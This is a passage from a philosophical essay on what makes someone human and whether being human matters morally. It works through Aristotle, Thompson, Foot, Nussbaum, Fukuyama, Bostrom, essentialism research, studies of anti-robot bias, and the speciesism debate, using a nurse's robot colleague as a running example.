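Aristotle supports the second step by asking whether a carpenter and a shoemaker could have functions while a human being had none, and by pointing out that eyes, hands and feet have functions. Neither comparison proves much. Carpenters have a function because people want tables, and eyes have one because the rest of the body uses them, but it isn't obvious what a whole human being is for. The hospital robot fits this step better than the nurse does, since a company built it to work on a ward.

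The third step is also risky because, if the robot reasons, then reason is not special to humans, and eliminating everything humans share with something else might leave nothing. A modern Aristotelian can drop the requirement that the human essence be unique to humans. Roughley's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the claim about reason to be about what structures human life, and reason could shape the way people eat, plan and quarrel even if other beings had it.

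The comparison with a lyre player raises another difficulty. Someone who plays the lyre badly is still a lyre player, but someone who has never touched one isn't. If being human were like that, a newborn who has never reasoned would not be human. Aristotle needs a way to say that a being can belong to a kind without doing what that kind does.

### The cat has four legs

In *The Representation of Life* (1995), the philosopher Michael Thompson describes a nature documentary whose narrator says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs in spring and nurses them for several weeks, while the screen shows one mother with exactly three. If those cubs die, the director can film another family in the summer without deceiving anyone, because the narrator was not describing those particular animals. Thompson calls such statements natural-historical judgments. One of his examples is that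 the domestic cat has four legs, which remains true even when a cat named Tibbles has three.

Thompson's judgments about a species, such as "the cat has four legs", differ from claims about most of its members. He points out that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying, although most mayflies die long before they can breed. His judgments also combine in a way that statistics do not. If the cat has four legs and the cat has two ears, then the cat has four legs and two ears. But if 90 per cent of cats had four legs and 90 per cent had two ears, as few as 80 per cent might have both. Combining enough true judgments about a species can even produce a description that fits none of its members, because every individual is imperfect in some way.

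Thompson uses these judgments to assess individuals by a simple rule:

The S is F. This S is not F. So this S is defective in that it is not F.

How cats live bears directly on Tibbles's condition, so the rule implies more than that the individual is unusual. By contrast, a colleague who doesn't drink coffee in an office where most people do is odd, but what the others drink has little bearing on her condition.

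The British philosopher Philippa Foot, who had taught Thompson, saw that too many differences would count as defects under the rule. Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, gives the example of the heart. It makes a sound as well as pumping blood, but a silent heart that pumped normally would not be defective. Foot therefore limits the rule to features that play a part in how an organism develops, survives and reproduces. A peacock needs its bright tail to attract mates, but a blue tit can live well without the blue patch on its head.

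This gives the right result for the stroke patient and the newborn without requiring either to have a hidden capacity for speech. Human beings speak and the patient can't, so he lacks something that belongs to the life of his kind, whereas a silent stone lacks nothing. The newborn's silence isn't a defect, because natural history describes a life in stages, and human beings start out unable to talk.

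But the rule begins with "this S", so anyone applying it must already know that the patient is a human being. Thompson doesn't offer a test for this. He thinks philosophers should ask how people describe life forms, the characteristic ways that kinds of organism live, instead of asking what a life form is. He discusses a double of himself that came into existence by accident. He suggests that its apparent arms might as well be deformed legs or mutilated wings. Its genes would not settle the matter, because one could ask whether they were defective too, and even twenty years of life would not give it a definite life form.

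The replica of the nurse created by lightning would be in the same position. If she broke her arm, a surgeon could not say that anything was wrong with it, which is hard to believe. The example also suggests that Thompson needs something like descent to connect individuals with their life forms. His view covers every patient on the ward, but probably only because they are all descended from humans.

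### From health to virtue

Foot extended this way of judging organisms to moral character. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that a just person is good as a human being in much the way that an oak with deep roots is good as an oak. She treated practical reason, the ability to act for reasons, as a faculty like sight. A person who can't see a tomato turning red is colour-blind, but a cat that can't see it has normal sight for a cat. Foot thought the standard for reasoning well likewise depends on the kind of creature and what creatures of that kind need.

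Philippa Foot did not reduce ethics to survival. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Philippa Foot*, John Hacker-Wright quotes her remark that other animals go for the good thing they see, whereas "human beings go for what they see as good". She thought that being unable to have children is a defect, but that choosing not to have them need not be. She also discussed a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose execution over serving in the SS. If a theory of rationality made his choice look dubious, she took that as a reason to reject the theory.

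Rosalind Hursthouse gives a more detailed version. According to Roughley, she judges social animals by how well their features serve four ends: their own survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain, and the proper working of the group. Humans can also ask whether they have good reason to do what they feel like doing, and this changes how they pursue all four ends. But the ends still limit what counts as a good reason. For example, Hursthouse doubts that impersonal benevolence is a virtue, presumably because people who cared equally about every child would look after their own rather badly.

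Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), pays more attention to people who need looking after. Children learn to think for themselves because adults feed them, answer their questions and correct their mistakes, and they still need other people to reason with when they are grown. MacIntyre concludes that humans flourish by taking part in local networks of people who support one another. If he is right, patients who can't wash or feed themselves are still living a human life, in a condition everyone has been through at least once.

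These accounts explain what is good for a human being better than they explain why anyone should care about that good. A geranium kept in a dark cupboard grows pale and thin. Thompson would count this as a natural defect, but few people think the gardener has wronged the plant. If the stroke patient has a claim to therapy and the geranium has no claim to light, something other than having a life form must explain the difference.

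### Capabilities, reasons and accountability

Martha Nussbaum openly builds her account of human nature from ethical judgment. She says such a theory should make people answer for themselves "which beings are fully human ones". Her list of central capabilities includes basic bodily needs as well as humour, play, autonomy and practical reason, and she allows additions. She sets three thresholds. A being below the lowest is not living a human life at all, one below the next is not living a fully human life, and one below the highest is not living a good human life. Nussbaum uses the two higher thresholds to decide when governments should help people with disabilities to rise above them.

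Nussbaum's lowest threshold is a test of who counts as human. She argues that having human parents isn't enough to pass it, and gives the example of children with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain. She therefore deliberately accepts a criterion that excludes some children of human parents. She may be right that such a child cannot have the kind of life her list describes, but a nurse looking after the child would still call her a human baby, and would be right by the criterion of descent.

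Christine Korsgaard argues that humans can't act at all without deciding whether their desires give them reasons to act. A hungry nurse in the middle of a shift, for example, has to decide whether her hunger is a reason to leave her patient. Korsgaard thinks this single feature transforms the rest of human life and gives humans "a whole new way of functioning well or badly". Roger Scruton instead thinks that holding one another to account transforms human life. When a colleague fails to turn up, the nurse resents it and expects an explanation, and he feels guilty if he doesn't have one. Scruton thinks other animals have no version of these emotions, because they involve a demand for an answer.

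Both features belong to persons and have little to do with being a primate. Persons could, as Roughley notes, include "synthetically created agents". The robot would be a person in this sense if it really weighed its reasons and answered for what it did. A patient with advanced dementia can do neither. Korsgaard and Scruton can explain better than Foot why the human form of life deserves respect, but their explanation rests on features that some humans lack and some machines might have.

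### Can nature supply the standard?

Evolutionary biologists find no use for the idea that one way of being human is the proper one, and Hull's argument against privileged traits applies here too. Hursthouse answers that other life scientists, such as those studying animal behaviour, routinely describe characteristic activities and defects. She also limits her claim to humans as they are now and have been for a few thousand years. Her answer is reasonable, but it means that if humans change enough, what is good for them will change too.

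Millum thinks biologists have the best method for finding out which natural-historical judgments are true. They can define a trait's function as whatever it did for an organism's ancestors that explains why the trait exists now. Sparrows, for example, have mottled brown feathers because such feathers hid earlier sparrows from predators. The definition allows for exceptions, so fertilising eggs is the function of sperm even though most sperm never do it. But natural selection is unlikely to have made people as virtuous as possible. If Foot accepts the definition, she can't count on justice being part of the human form. If she rejects it, she has to explain how else to tell a true judgment from a guess.

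Parisa Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, presents a dilemma for Foot's followers, who want a standard that is part of nature and also agrees with considered moral judgment. If they take the standard from evolutionary biology, terrible things may count as good. Critics cite research suggesting, for instance, that humans care too much about dominance for any kind of justice, or that infanticide by mothers sometimes served survival and reproduction. Other scholars dispute some of this research, but Moosavi doubts that better findings would match people's moral views either. If Foot's followers instead choose the standard to fit those views, it is unclear why it should count as natural.

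Micah Lott and Hacker-Wright reply that empirical science can't settle what is good in a human life. Lott's reason is that humans characteristically live by practical reason, and one learns what good reasoning is by becoming wise. Moosavi agrees that this helps protect the virtues, but says it leaves the claim to naturalism without support. She recommends that both sides look at recent work on organisms in evolutionary and developmental biology.

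Tim Lewens suspects that the approach is folk biology. People readily believe that species have built-in purposes, but they believe the same about races and genders, so their belief is poor evidence that species have such purposes. Thompson can answer that even biologists need the concept of a life form. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but growth or self-maintenance in a condor, so an observer has to know what kind of organism is involved to say which is happening. In *Apprehending Human Form* (2004, published online in 2010), Thompson also argues against an "exaggerated empiricism" about how people know the human form. On Roughley's account, Thompson holds that anyone who thinks of herself as eating or in pain already relies on some idea of that form.

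Thompson may be right that people can't do without an idea of the human form, but the idea they have could still be wrong. Natural-historical judgments are hard to correct because they allow for exceptions, which helps the stroke patient but also protects prejudice from counterexamples. Aristotle thought that women's power to deliberate lacks authority. A follower who called this natural history could treat every woman who governed well as an exception, like the cat with three legs.

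Disabled people have their own reasons to distrust a norm for the species. Shane Glackin, whom Roughley cites, objects that such a norm disrespects the right of deaf communities, for example, to set the standards for their own forms of life. Foot's example of the blue tit offers part of a reply. A difference is a defect only if it hinders the creature's life, and a deaf woman among people who sign can argue and gossip as well as anyone. Nussbaum adds that society should first aim to make people independent, and only then to care for them. We can also say that a leg is broken without thinking less of its owner. Still, Foot's theory applies the word "defect" to both blindness and cruelty. She separates them by holding people responsible only for defects of the will, but readers can easily miss the distinction.

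Nussbaum avoids the problems with biology by using ethical judgments to choose what goes on the list, but then the list can't justify those judgments. She can reply that people always revise their principles and their particular judgments in light of each other, and that the list helps them do it. Thompson reads Foot in a similar way. In his view, nobody discovers by studying humans from outside that justice gives them reasons to act, and people's confidence that it does is, at a certain level, groundless.

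That may be as much as any ethical theory can offer, but it doesn't help the nurse exclude her colleague. If people decide what belongs to the human form by asking what they value, they can't use that form to prove that robots don't matter.

### Whether a machine has a form of life

For Thompson, a living thing is whatever has a life form that natural-historical judgments can describe. He criticises the lists of "signs of life" in biology textbooks, which include organisation, growth, response to stimuli and reproduction, and points out that a fresh corpse is still highly organised. A description of the human life form would mention birth, a long and helpless childhood, hunger, illness and death. A language model goes through none of these, but Thompson would want a better argument for concluding that it has no life form.

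Statements about machines, such as "The carburettor mixes air and fuel", can look a lot like "The heart pumps blood". Thompson answers that techniques depend on what people think in a way that life forms do not. A technique is only a possible one until someone thinks of it, whereas a beetle already lives in its own way before anyone describes it. By this test, the hospital robot has a design but no life form. If it loses an arm, it no longer meets its designers' specification, but there may be no further sense in which something has gone wrong for the robot.

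Language models fit the test less neatly, because their makers discover many of their abilities only after training. Even so, the obvious entries in a model's natural history are all things people do to it. Engineers train it, release it and eventually replace it.

The robots that grow from seeds would have a life form, but not a human one, since their way of living would not depend on what anyone thought about it. Thompson allows that other forms of life might have other kinds of practical reason, just as they have other kinds of eyes. Other forms of life might also need other virtues. Foot once described the virtues as correctives to common human failings, such as excessive appetite, so a being that was never hungry or greedy would have little use for temperance. Aristotle's "complete life" would also be hard to apply to a being that could run forever and had no childhood or old age.

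A system that learns from human writing might share only part of the human form of life. Roughley agrees with Herder that language changes the rest of a speaker's life, and adds that language makes new practices possible. A language model takes part in some of those practices, such as arguing and explaining. It can tell a new father how to feed a baby, although it has never needed to be fed itself. Korsgaard and Scruton would have to ask whether it governs itself by reasons and can answer for what it does. Hursthouse and MacIntyre tie reasons to the needs of a social animal, so they could say that a fluent speaker without such needs shares rather little of human life.

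Some recent writing on AI, including the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, considers feeling, embodiment and vulnerability as well as intelligence. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues that solving problems faster than people doesn't make AI "superhuman", because it lacks empathy, conscious self-reflection and the capacity to feel pain or love. Her objection to speed as a measure of humanity doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, since a machine could surpass every mathematician without being a friend to anyone. But she also writes that an AI tool is "dark inside", which is a claim about consciousness and needs separate evidence.

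The American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics asks in *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026) whether reason, bodily form or the capacity to love defines human beings. It also asks whether machines made from sand should exalt people, who are themselves dust, or humble them further. The council expects people to differ in how they understand themselves, but thinks a shared human nature gives them shared concerns.

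Embodiment, dependence and mortality belong in a description of human life, but they make a poor test of who is human. If doctors cured a woman of ageing, she would be unusual but still human. These traits also don't distinguish people from cattle, since a calf is born, depends on its mother and dies. People's responses to these facts, such as writing wills and sitting up with the dying, seem more distinctive, although a robot may also sit up with the dying.

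Having a different form of life does not by itself imply a lower moral status. A kind's natural history sets a standard only for members of that kind. A robot that never eats is therefore not a defective human being, just as a wolf without a sting is not a defective bee. Korsgaard and Scruton offer self-government or accountability as a ground for ranking some beings above others, but a robot might have these too.

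A different form of life does imply different needs. If the nurse's colleague did not share the human form of life, the nurse never had to save it any lunch. But whether it would have been acceptable for her to lock it in a cupboard for the weekend depends on whether being there would have been bad for it in a way that matters more than what happens to the geranium.

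## An essence that cannot be listed

Reason, human descent, a rational nature and a way of life have each left out someone the nurse cares about, or failed to explain why that person matters. She might conclude that picking only one was a mistake. Perhaps the human essence is something they make up together, and she can be sure her colleague lacked it without being able to say exactly what it is.

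### Fukuyama's Factor X

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) gave this view its best-known form in *Our Posthuman Future*, a book about the dangers of biotechnology. He begins with the demand for equal respect. People choose friends and spouses for their looks, talents and manners, but a court ought to disregard these, along with colour, sex and class. He reasons that if everyone deserves the same basic respect, something worthy of that respect, which he calls Factor X, must remain when we strip away a person's accidental features.

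He considers the usual candidates for Factor X, including reason, moral choice, language, sociability, feeling and consciousness, and says that it is all of them joined in a human whole, not any one alone. He thinks newborns have it because they have the genes that allow a human being to develop into such a whole. He also thinks the idea makes sense without religion. Christians trace human dignity to God's image, but he reads Aldous Huxley and C. S. Lewis, who both feared what technology might do to human nature, as allowing other grounds for dignity.

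Equal respect does not by itself show that people share a remainder. Every adult citizen has one vote partly because the alternatives turned out badly, and nobody explains this by a hidden property they all share. Citizens might owe one another equal respect for a similar reason. Fukuyama could reply that such a reason would disappear whenever it became convenient to treat some people worse, so dignity should rest on something about the people themselves.

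A reviewer in The Christian Century agrees that rights need that kind of support but finds Factor X thin, and asks what has happened to faith, hope and love. Adding them to the list wouldn't capture the whole if no list can. But Fukuyama describes the whole by naming its parts, so readers naturally wonder whether he has named the right ones.

### What a whole might add

There is a good case for an essence of this kind. The same notes in a different order make a different tune, while a tune played in another key is still the same tune, even though every note has changed. A list of the notes leaves out how they are related, which is what makes them a tune. Human capacities may depend on one another in a similar way. Grief, for example, seems to need memory, attachment and some understanding of death, but a being might have all three separately without grieving.

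People also recognise many things they can't define. An experienced nurse sometimes realises a patient is about to get worse before she can point to an abnormal reading. People can also name a thing long before they know what it is, as they did with gold. An inquiry into dignity doesn't have to start with a definition either. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* points to the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who began by describing how people experience dignity, without first settling what it ultimately rests on.

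These are good reasons not to dismiss a human essence merely because nobody can list it, but they do little to exclude the robot. If the essence lies in how capacities fit together, something with circuits could presumably have it too, just as a tune is the same on a violin or a trumpet. As far as anyone could tell, the robot's capacities fit together, since it joked when the ward was quiet and stopped when somebody was dying.

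Fukuyama imagines a robot with heat sensors in its fingers that pulls its hand out of a fire without feeling any pain. He says it might pass for human in conversation and still lack feelings, which he considers the most important quality of a human being. He may be right, but then the robot is excluded for lacking a single part of the whole, and the question is whether a machine can feel.

The comparison with the experienced nurse is also less helpful than it seems. She usually knows by the next morning whether she was right about the patient, and years of such corrections have trained her judgment, but nothing has ever corrected her judgments about Factor X.

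Some patients, such as a woman with advanced dementia, have also lost most of the capacities that make up the whole, so Fukuyama has to rely on her genes to say that she has Factor X. But the woman whom the chemists assembled had human genes too, so if genes are enough, an artificial being can have Factor X.

### Bostrom's reply

Fukuyama worries more about parents using genetic engineering to improve their children than about robots. He thinks political equality depends on the belief that everyone shares an essence, and that equality might not survive if some people no longer shared it. *All Too Human*, a review of the book from In These Times, argues that this worry is in tension with his view of human complexity, because if any change to the genes may upset the human whole, engineers are unlikely to get far with traits such as memory or competitiveness.

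Nick Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies as a transhumanist, someone who wants people to be free to extend their lives and abilities with technology. He distinguishes dignity as moral status, in particular a right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence, which some people have more of than others. He argues that posthumans, beings whose abilities far exceed those of present humans, could have both kinds.

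Bostrom suggests that Fukuyama's fear comes from picturing moral recognition as fixed in amount, like an oval that people can reshape but not enlarge. Bostrom sees no evidence that the amount is fixed. The set of people with full moral status has grown as Western societies have extended it to men without property, to women and to people who are not white. He would like these societies to keep extending it to all who need it, whether "flesh or silicon".

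The historical point is strong, but some experiments are less reassuring. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines have social and emotional abilities, people attribute something like a human mind to them, and then see actual people as less human and treat them worse. PsyPost describes an experiment in which a dancing robot had this effect. When the robot also had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, the effect reversed, and seeing it dance made people seem more human. Changes in how people answer a questionnaire after seeing a robot are far less serious than a loss of legal rights, but they suggest that recognising machines could do humans some harm.

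Bostrom says that dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its pedigree or causal origin. This would give the nurse's replica the same dignity as the nurse, which seems right. But he sets aside foetuses, patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease and brain-dead people as borderline cases to decide separately. Defenders of Factor X worry especially about these cases. Bostrom gives good reasons to think that the moral circle can admit new members without excluding existing ones, but he doesn't explain why a woman with severe dementia still belongs in it.

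### An essence with nothing in it

Psychologists can explain why Factor X seems so plausible without supposing that it exists. In 1989 Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed that people think as if things had essences, a tendency they called psychological essentialism. A person's idea of a tiger includes stripes and teeth, but also a placeholder for whatever makes the animal a tiger. The person may fill this placeholder with a theory about genes, or leave it empty and assume that a zoologist could fill it. Medin and Ortony did not claim that tigers really have essences.

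Experiments that Frank Keil published in the same year show how children come to think this way. He told them about a raccoon whose fur doctors had shaved and dyed black, with a white stripe down the back. The doctors had also put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, and a picture showed that it now looked just like a skunk. Most kindergartners said it was a skunk, while most fourth-graders, who are about nine, said it was still a raccoon. The older children thought some things could change kind, since they agreed that a coffee pot rebuilt as a bird feeder was now a bird feeder. Even the youngest children denied that doctors could turn a porcupine into a cactus.

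The children who insisted that the animal was still a raccoon probably couldn't have said what makes something a raccoon. The nurse judges her colleague much as they judged the porcupine, because she too thinks that no change in appearance could move the colleague from one basic category to another.

Susan Gelman's research suggests that the habit starts earlier than Keil's raccoon study implies. She and Henry Wellman told four-year-olds about a calf that grew up among pigs, and most said it would moo and have a straight tail. Young children also said a dog would no longer be a dog without its blood and bones, but would still be one without its fur. In *The Essential Child* (2003), Gelman argued that essentialism is an early bias in human thinking and that parents don't teach it directly.

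Nick Haslam, an Australian psychologist, studied what people mean when they see others as more or less human. He found two senses of humanness. Uniquely human traits, such as civility and rationality, are those that people think other animals lack. Traits of human nature, such as warmth and curiosity, are those that people consider typical of humans or fundamental to them, even if dogs have them too. Denying people uniquely human traits likens them to animals, while denying them traits of human nature likens them to machines.

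Haslam and his colleagues also found that people tend to see traits of human nature as deep and inborn, and uniquely human traits as learned. This may explain why a machine can seem to lack the human essence however well it reasons. People comparing humans with machines think of warmth and feeling, which are typical of humans but not unique to them.

### Robots described as human in every way

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments about robots much like the nurse's colleague. It uses "speciesism" to mean a tendency to rank robots lower because they do not belong to the human species. Whether that tendency is wrong is a separate question. In four of the experiments, the researchers showed people a photograph of a human and told some of them that it showed an advanced robot.

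| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Comfort with the figure in a picture (0–10) | Today's robot 4.3; humanlike robot 5.7; human 7.0 |
| 2 | 301 | Consciousness and a soul (0–10) | Today's robot 0.9; humanlike robot 1.7; human 8.6 |
| 3 | 201 | Consciousness, a soul, empathy and experience of meaning (0–10) | Humanlike robot 1.7; human 7.0 |
| 4 | 200 | Comfort in a shop with robot staff (0–10) | After a talk denying that robots could have minds 3.9; after a talk defending it 5.1 |
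| 5 | 610 | Opinion of the service (0–10) | Humanlike robot 5.7; robot first presented as human 5.5; human 6.4 |
| 6 | 519 | Moral concern for a humanlike robot (0–100) | Robot that dies in radioactive mines 35.3; robot that wears out 49.5; robot with no further description 51.1 |

The gap in the second experiment is nearly three standard deviations, although the photograph was the same. In the third, the ratings stayed very low even though people were told that the robots would be indistinguishable from humans. People who thought of the figure as less of a living organism also attributed less consciousness, empathy and so on to it. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that biology explains the difference.

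That conclusion may be correct, but the evidence for it is indirect. The word "robot" lowered scores on both sets of questions, and a statistical model of those scores can't establish which belief caused the other. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) still lists as an open question whether people think sentience requires biology, a certain process of creation or something non-physical.

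De Freitas and colleagues also claim that people do not judge such robots rationally, but the first five experiments don't support this. The description in the third experiment explained "indistinguishable" by how the robots would look, move, talk and work. One can accept all of that and still doubt that the robots would be conscious. If two bottles look the same but one is labelled "bleach", it makes sense to treat them differently. The low ratings show that people consider what they believe about a robot's insides, which is a mistake only if those beliefs are wrong or irrelevant.

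The judgments people made in the sixth experiment are harder to justify. Everyone heard that the robots were indistinguishable from humans "both physically and mentally". But people who also heard that the robots worked in radioactive mines and died early thought them less able to understand that they were being harmed. They rated this ability 40 out of 100, while people who heard nothing about mines or death rated it 47. Working in a mine doesn't make a robot less aware of harm. The researchers think people lowered their opinion of the robots to feel better about using them, as earlier studies found people do with animals they eat.

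The drop in perceived understanding was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the drop in moral concern was about twice as large. The researchers registered their plans in advance only for this experiment and the fifth.

Responses varied with people's views of robots. Two days before the fifth experiment, participants rated their agreement with statements such as the claim that robots will always count for less than humans. The third or so who agreed least later rated the robot's service about as highly as the human's. The Sentience Institute similarly reports that, in its surveys, "substratism", or prejudice based on what a being is made of, was among the strongest predictors of moral consideration for AIs.

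Labels also affect how people respond to conversation. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than humans did in such conversations, but only when people believed it was human.

### Which traits people call essential

People may also fill the placeholder differently as machines improve. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that soon after a program began beating the best players of the board game Go, people were discussing what it still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the study that followed. Santoro and Monin listed ten human traits that AI seemed to share, such as language and logic, and ten that it seemed to lack, such as humour and love. They checked the division by asking 200 people how capable humans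 and AI were on each trait.

About 800 people then took part in an experiment in which half read an article about an AI revolution and half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They all rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the traits that machines seemed to lack. Santoro and Monin had also expected lower ratings for logic and language, but did not find them. The same pattern appeared in further experiments, which brought the total number of participants to nearly 5,000.

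These readers moved in the same direction as Safranski when he replaced intelligence with spirit, but they also kept intelligence. The change needn't be irrational. Someone describing a whale will probably mention its lungs if she has just been thinking about sharks, and its flippers if she has been thinking about elephants. Both descriptions are correct, but what a whale is doesn't depend on the comparison. If ratings of what is essential to humans change after people read a single article, they are poor evidence of what the human essence is.

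Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. They expect more traits to move to the shared list, and already wonder whether people who use such systems every day still respond in the same way. In a later study, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) questioned people before and after they saw responses from language models. Afterwards, people considered their own abilities to act and to feel less uniquely human, although they rated these abilities more highly.

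The two findings are compatible because Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to humans, while Jacobs and colleagues asked what is unique to them, a distinction similar to Haslam's. Someone might come to think that feeling matters more to being human while becoming less sure that only humans feel.

### The debunking argument

This research suggests an argument against trusting the nurse's feeling that something was missing from her colleague.

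1. People readily suppose that the members of a kind share a hidden essence, even when they have no idea what it is.
2. When they learn that something is a machine, this habit makes them feel that it lacks the human essence.
3. They would have this feeling whether or not the machine lacked anything of the sort.
4. A feeling that people would have either way is weak evidence.
5. So the feeling that machines lack the human essence is weak evidence that they do.

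The nurse's feeling that the robot lacks the human essence could be weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before the panel opened, she would have given a 50 per cent chance that a robot like this lacks the essence. Suppose too that 95 per cent of people would feel that the essence was missing if it were missing, and 90 per cent would feel this even if it were present. Her feeling should then raise the probability from 50 per cent to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51 per cent. If only 20 per cent of people would have the feeling when the essence was present, the probability would rise to 95/(95 + 20), or about 83 per cent.

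The argument therefore depends on the third step, and one might object that many people don't have the feeling at all. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports a study in which most people attributed some conscious experience to language models, and the more they used the models, the more likely they were to do so. De Freitas and colleagues mention that cultures influenced by Shinto see souls in nonliving objects. But *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found that people who had formed deep attachments to chatbots still denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.

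Such variation would help the nurse only if people who have the feeling were more likely to be right. Culture and time spent with a chatbot probably affect the feeling without giving people much insight into what goes on inside a machine.

A better objection is that the habit is often reliable. People were right to suppose that gold had a hidden nature, and the fourth-graders were right about the raccoon, at least if descent decides its species. But the habit also leads people to believe in racial and national essences that do not exist. To know whether it is reliable about humans and machines, the nurse would need independent evidence of what humans have and machines lack, and if she had that evidence, she would no longer need to rely on the feeling.

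*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) makes the related complaint that people accept what an AI system does as evidence of its abilities, but reply that it is only silicon and software when its behaviour suggests preferences or experiences. The paper grants that material might matter but argues that it is suspicious to bring it up only at that point. This is less suspicious than it looks, because a calculator can get a sum right without feeling anything. One can consistently ignore what it is made of when checking the sum and ask about it when wondering whether the calculator is in pain.

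The same paper also asks what people would accept as evidence that they are wrong. Like Safranski, believers in an unlisted essence have trouble answering, because they can't say what would show that a machine had Factor X.

Nevertheless, the debunking argument doesn't show that there is no human essence, or that machines have one. People may fear snakes because of an inherited bias, but some snakes are venomous. The argument also doesn't affect reasons that don't rely on the feeling, such as Ross's claim that no physical process really adds. Refuting Ross requires finding a mistake in his reasoning, which a theory about how children think about animals doesn't do.

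The same point also counts against feelings that favour the robot. People object to videos of someone hitting a robot, as *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* notes, and may do so without believing that it can feel anything. The nurse's ten years of fondness for her robot colleague are therefore not much better evidence than her reaction to the open panel, because she might have liked it just as much if it had never experienced anything.

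## Whether being human matters morally in itself

The nurse can distrust her feelings about the robot and still know from ancestry who on the ward is human. But ancestry doesn't explain why being human should matter morally. Most people would find it odd to ask why. If she rescued a patient from a fire before a laboratory monkey, nobody would expect her to give any reason beyond the patient being human. Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over whether that is a reason at all.

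### Singer's charge

Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that being human does not matter morally in itself. He adopted the word "speciesism", which the British psychologist Richard Ryder had coined a few years earlier, and compared favouring one's own species to racism and sexism. His principle is that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. This doesn't require equal treatment, because interests differ. A slap that makes a baby cry may hardly bother a horse, and a pig would not benefit from the right to vote. But if a pig and a child are in equal pain, Singer thinks the pig's pain matters just as much.

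People who disagree usually appeal to reason. Bauer and Svolba point out in *Justice at the Margins* that most of us think we may own, neuter or even eat animals but not humans, and that we generally justify this by saying that only humans are rational. But some humans are not rational, and critics of human superiority have based an argument on this.

1. If every human being has a higher moral status than any other animal, some capacity must give it to them.
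2. Any capacity that all humans have, some other animals have too.
3. Any capacity that only humans have, some humans lack.
4. So no capacity gives every human being a higher moral status than any other animal.
5. So not every human being has a higher moral status than any other animal.

The second and third premises are logically equivalent, since each rules out a capacity that all humans have and no other animal has. Stating both helps because some proposed capacities, such as the ability to feel pain, belong to nearly every human but also to mice, while others, such as the ability to do algebra, are missing in newborns as well as mice.

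Newborns are the easier case, because most of them will learn to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* notes that people treat potential as important when they give music scholarships to promising children. Potential may not give a child rights, as Feinberg argued, but it might give others a reason to protect her future. An appeal to potential doesn't cover people whose cognitive disabilities are both severe and permanent, so the argument depends mainly on them.

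Eva Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, has questioned whether anyone can be certain that a particular human being has only the capacities of an animal. *Our Fellow Creatures* (McMahan 2005) assumes that there are such people. Infants with anencephaly have no capacity for consciousness and most adults far surpass any ape, so it would be surprising if no human brain developed to a level in between. That seems right, but a doctor can't use it to identify which patients are at that level, and it is easy to underestimate a patient who can't speak.

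McMahan defends what James Rachels, another American philosopher, called moral individualism. On this view, how others may treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to. Most people accept one implication of this view, that if it is wrong to do something to a human because she has a certain characteristic, it is also wrong to do it to an animal that has the same characteristic. They reject the other implication, that if an animal's lack of some characteristic makes it permissible to use the animal, it is also permissible to use a human who lacks it.

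McMahan thinks that beliefs about animals need to change more than beliefs about disabled people. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, if the two had the same moral status, well below full human status, researchers could use some disabled people in any experiment, however harmful, for which they may use comparable animals. Nearly everyone finds this abhorrent, so many philosophers have rejected the first premise and looked for something other than a person's present capacities that could give her a higher status.

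### Cohen and the normal members of a kind

In 1986, the American philosopher Carl Cohen defended medical experiments on animals. He argued that people whose disabilities prevent them from making moral judgments still belong to the moral community, because "the issue is one of kind". His argument requires only that moral judgment is normal for human beings, which is a more modest claim than Lee and George's view that every individual human has a root capacity for reason.

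People sometimes reward individuals for what their group can do. When a football team wins a cup, a reserve who never played gets a medal too, and few people think this unfair. But the organisers decide who gets a medal, whereas Cohen doesn't think anyone decides who has moral status.

McMahan objects that a feature typical of a kind does not become part of an individual's nature just because she belongs to that kind. He imagines that all human beings deserve hell because they are born with original sin, unless Jesus saves them. For some unknown reason, God creates one woman without original sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If the normal members of her kind determined what she deserved, she would deserve hell too, but a just God would surely consider whether she herself was sinful. McMahan suspects that Cohen's argument appeals to people because they usually see it applied to individuals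 who benefit from it.

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan also imagines a chimpanzee, the Superchimp, whose brain grows after gene therapy until he has roughly the mind of a human child. McMahan uses the example to argue against the idea that misfortune means falling below what is normal for one's species. If the Superchimp lost his new abilities, he would only return to what is normal for a chimpanzee, yet the loss would be terrible for him. Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, replies that McMahan's own theory of deprivation allows more comparison with an individual's species than he admits.

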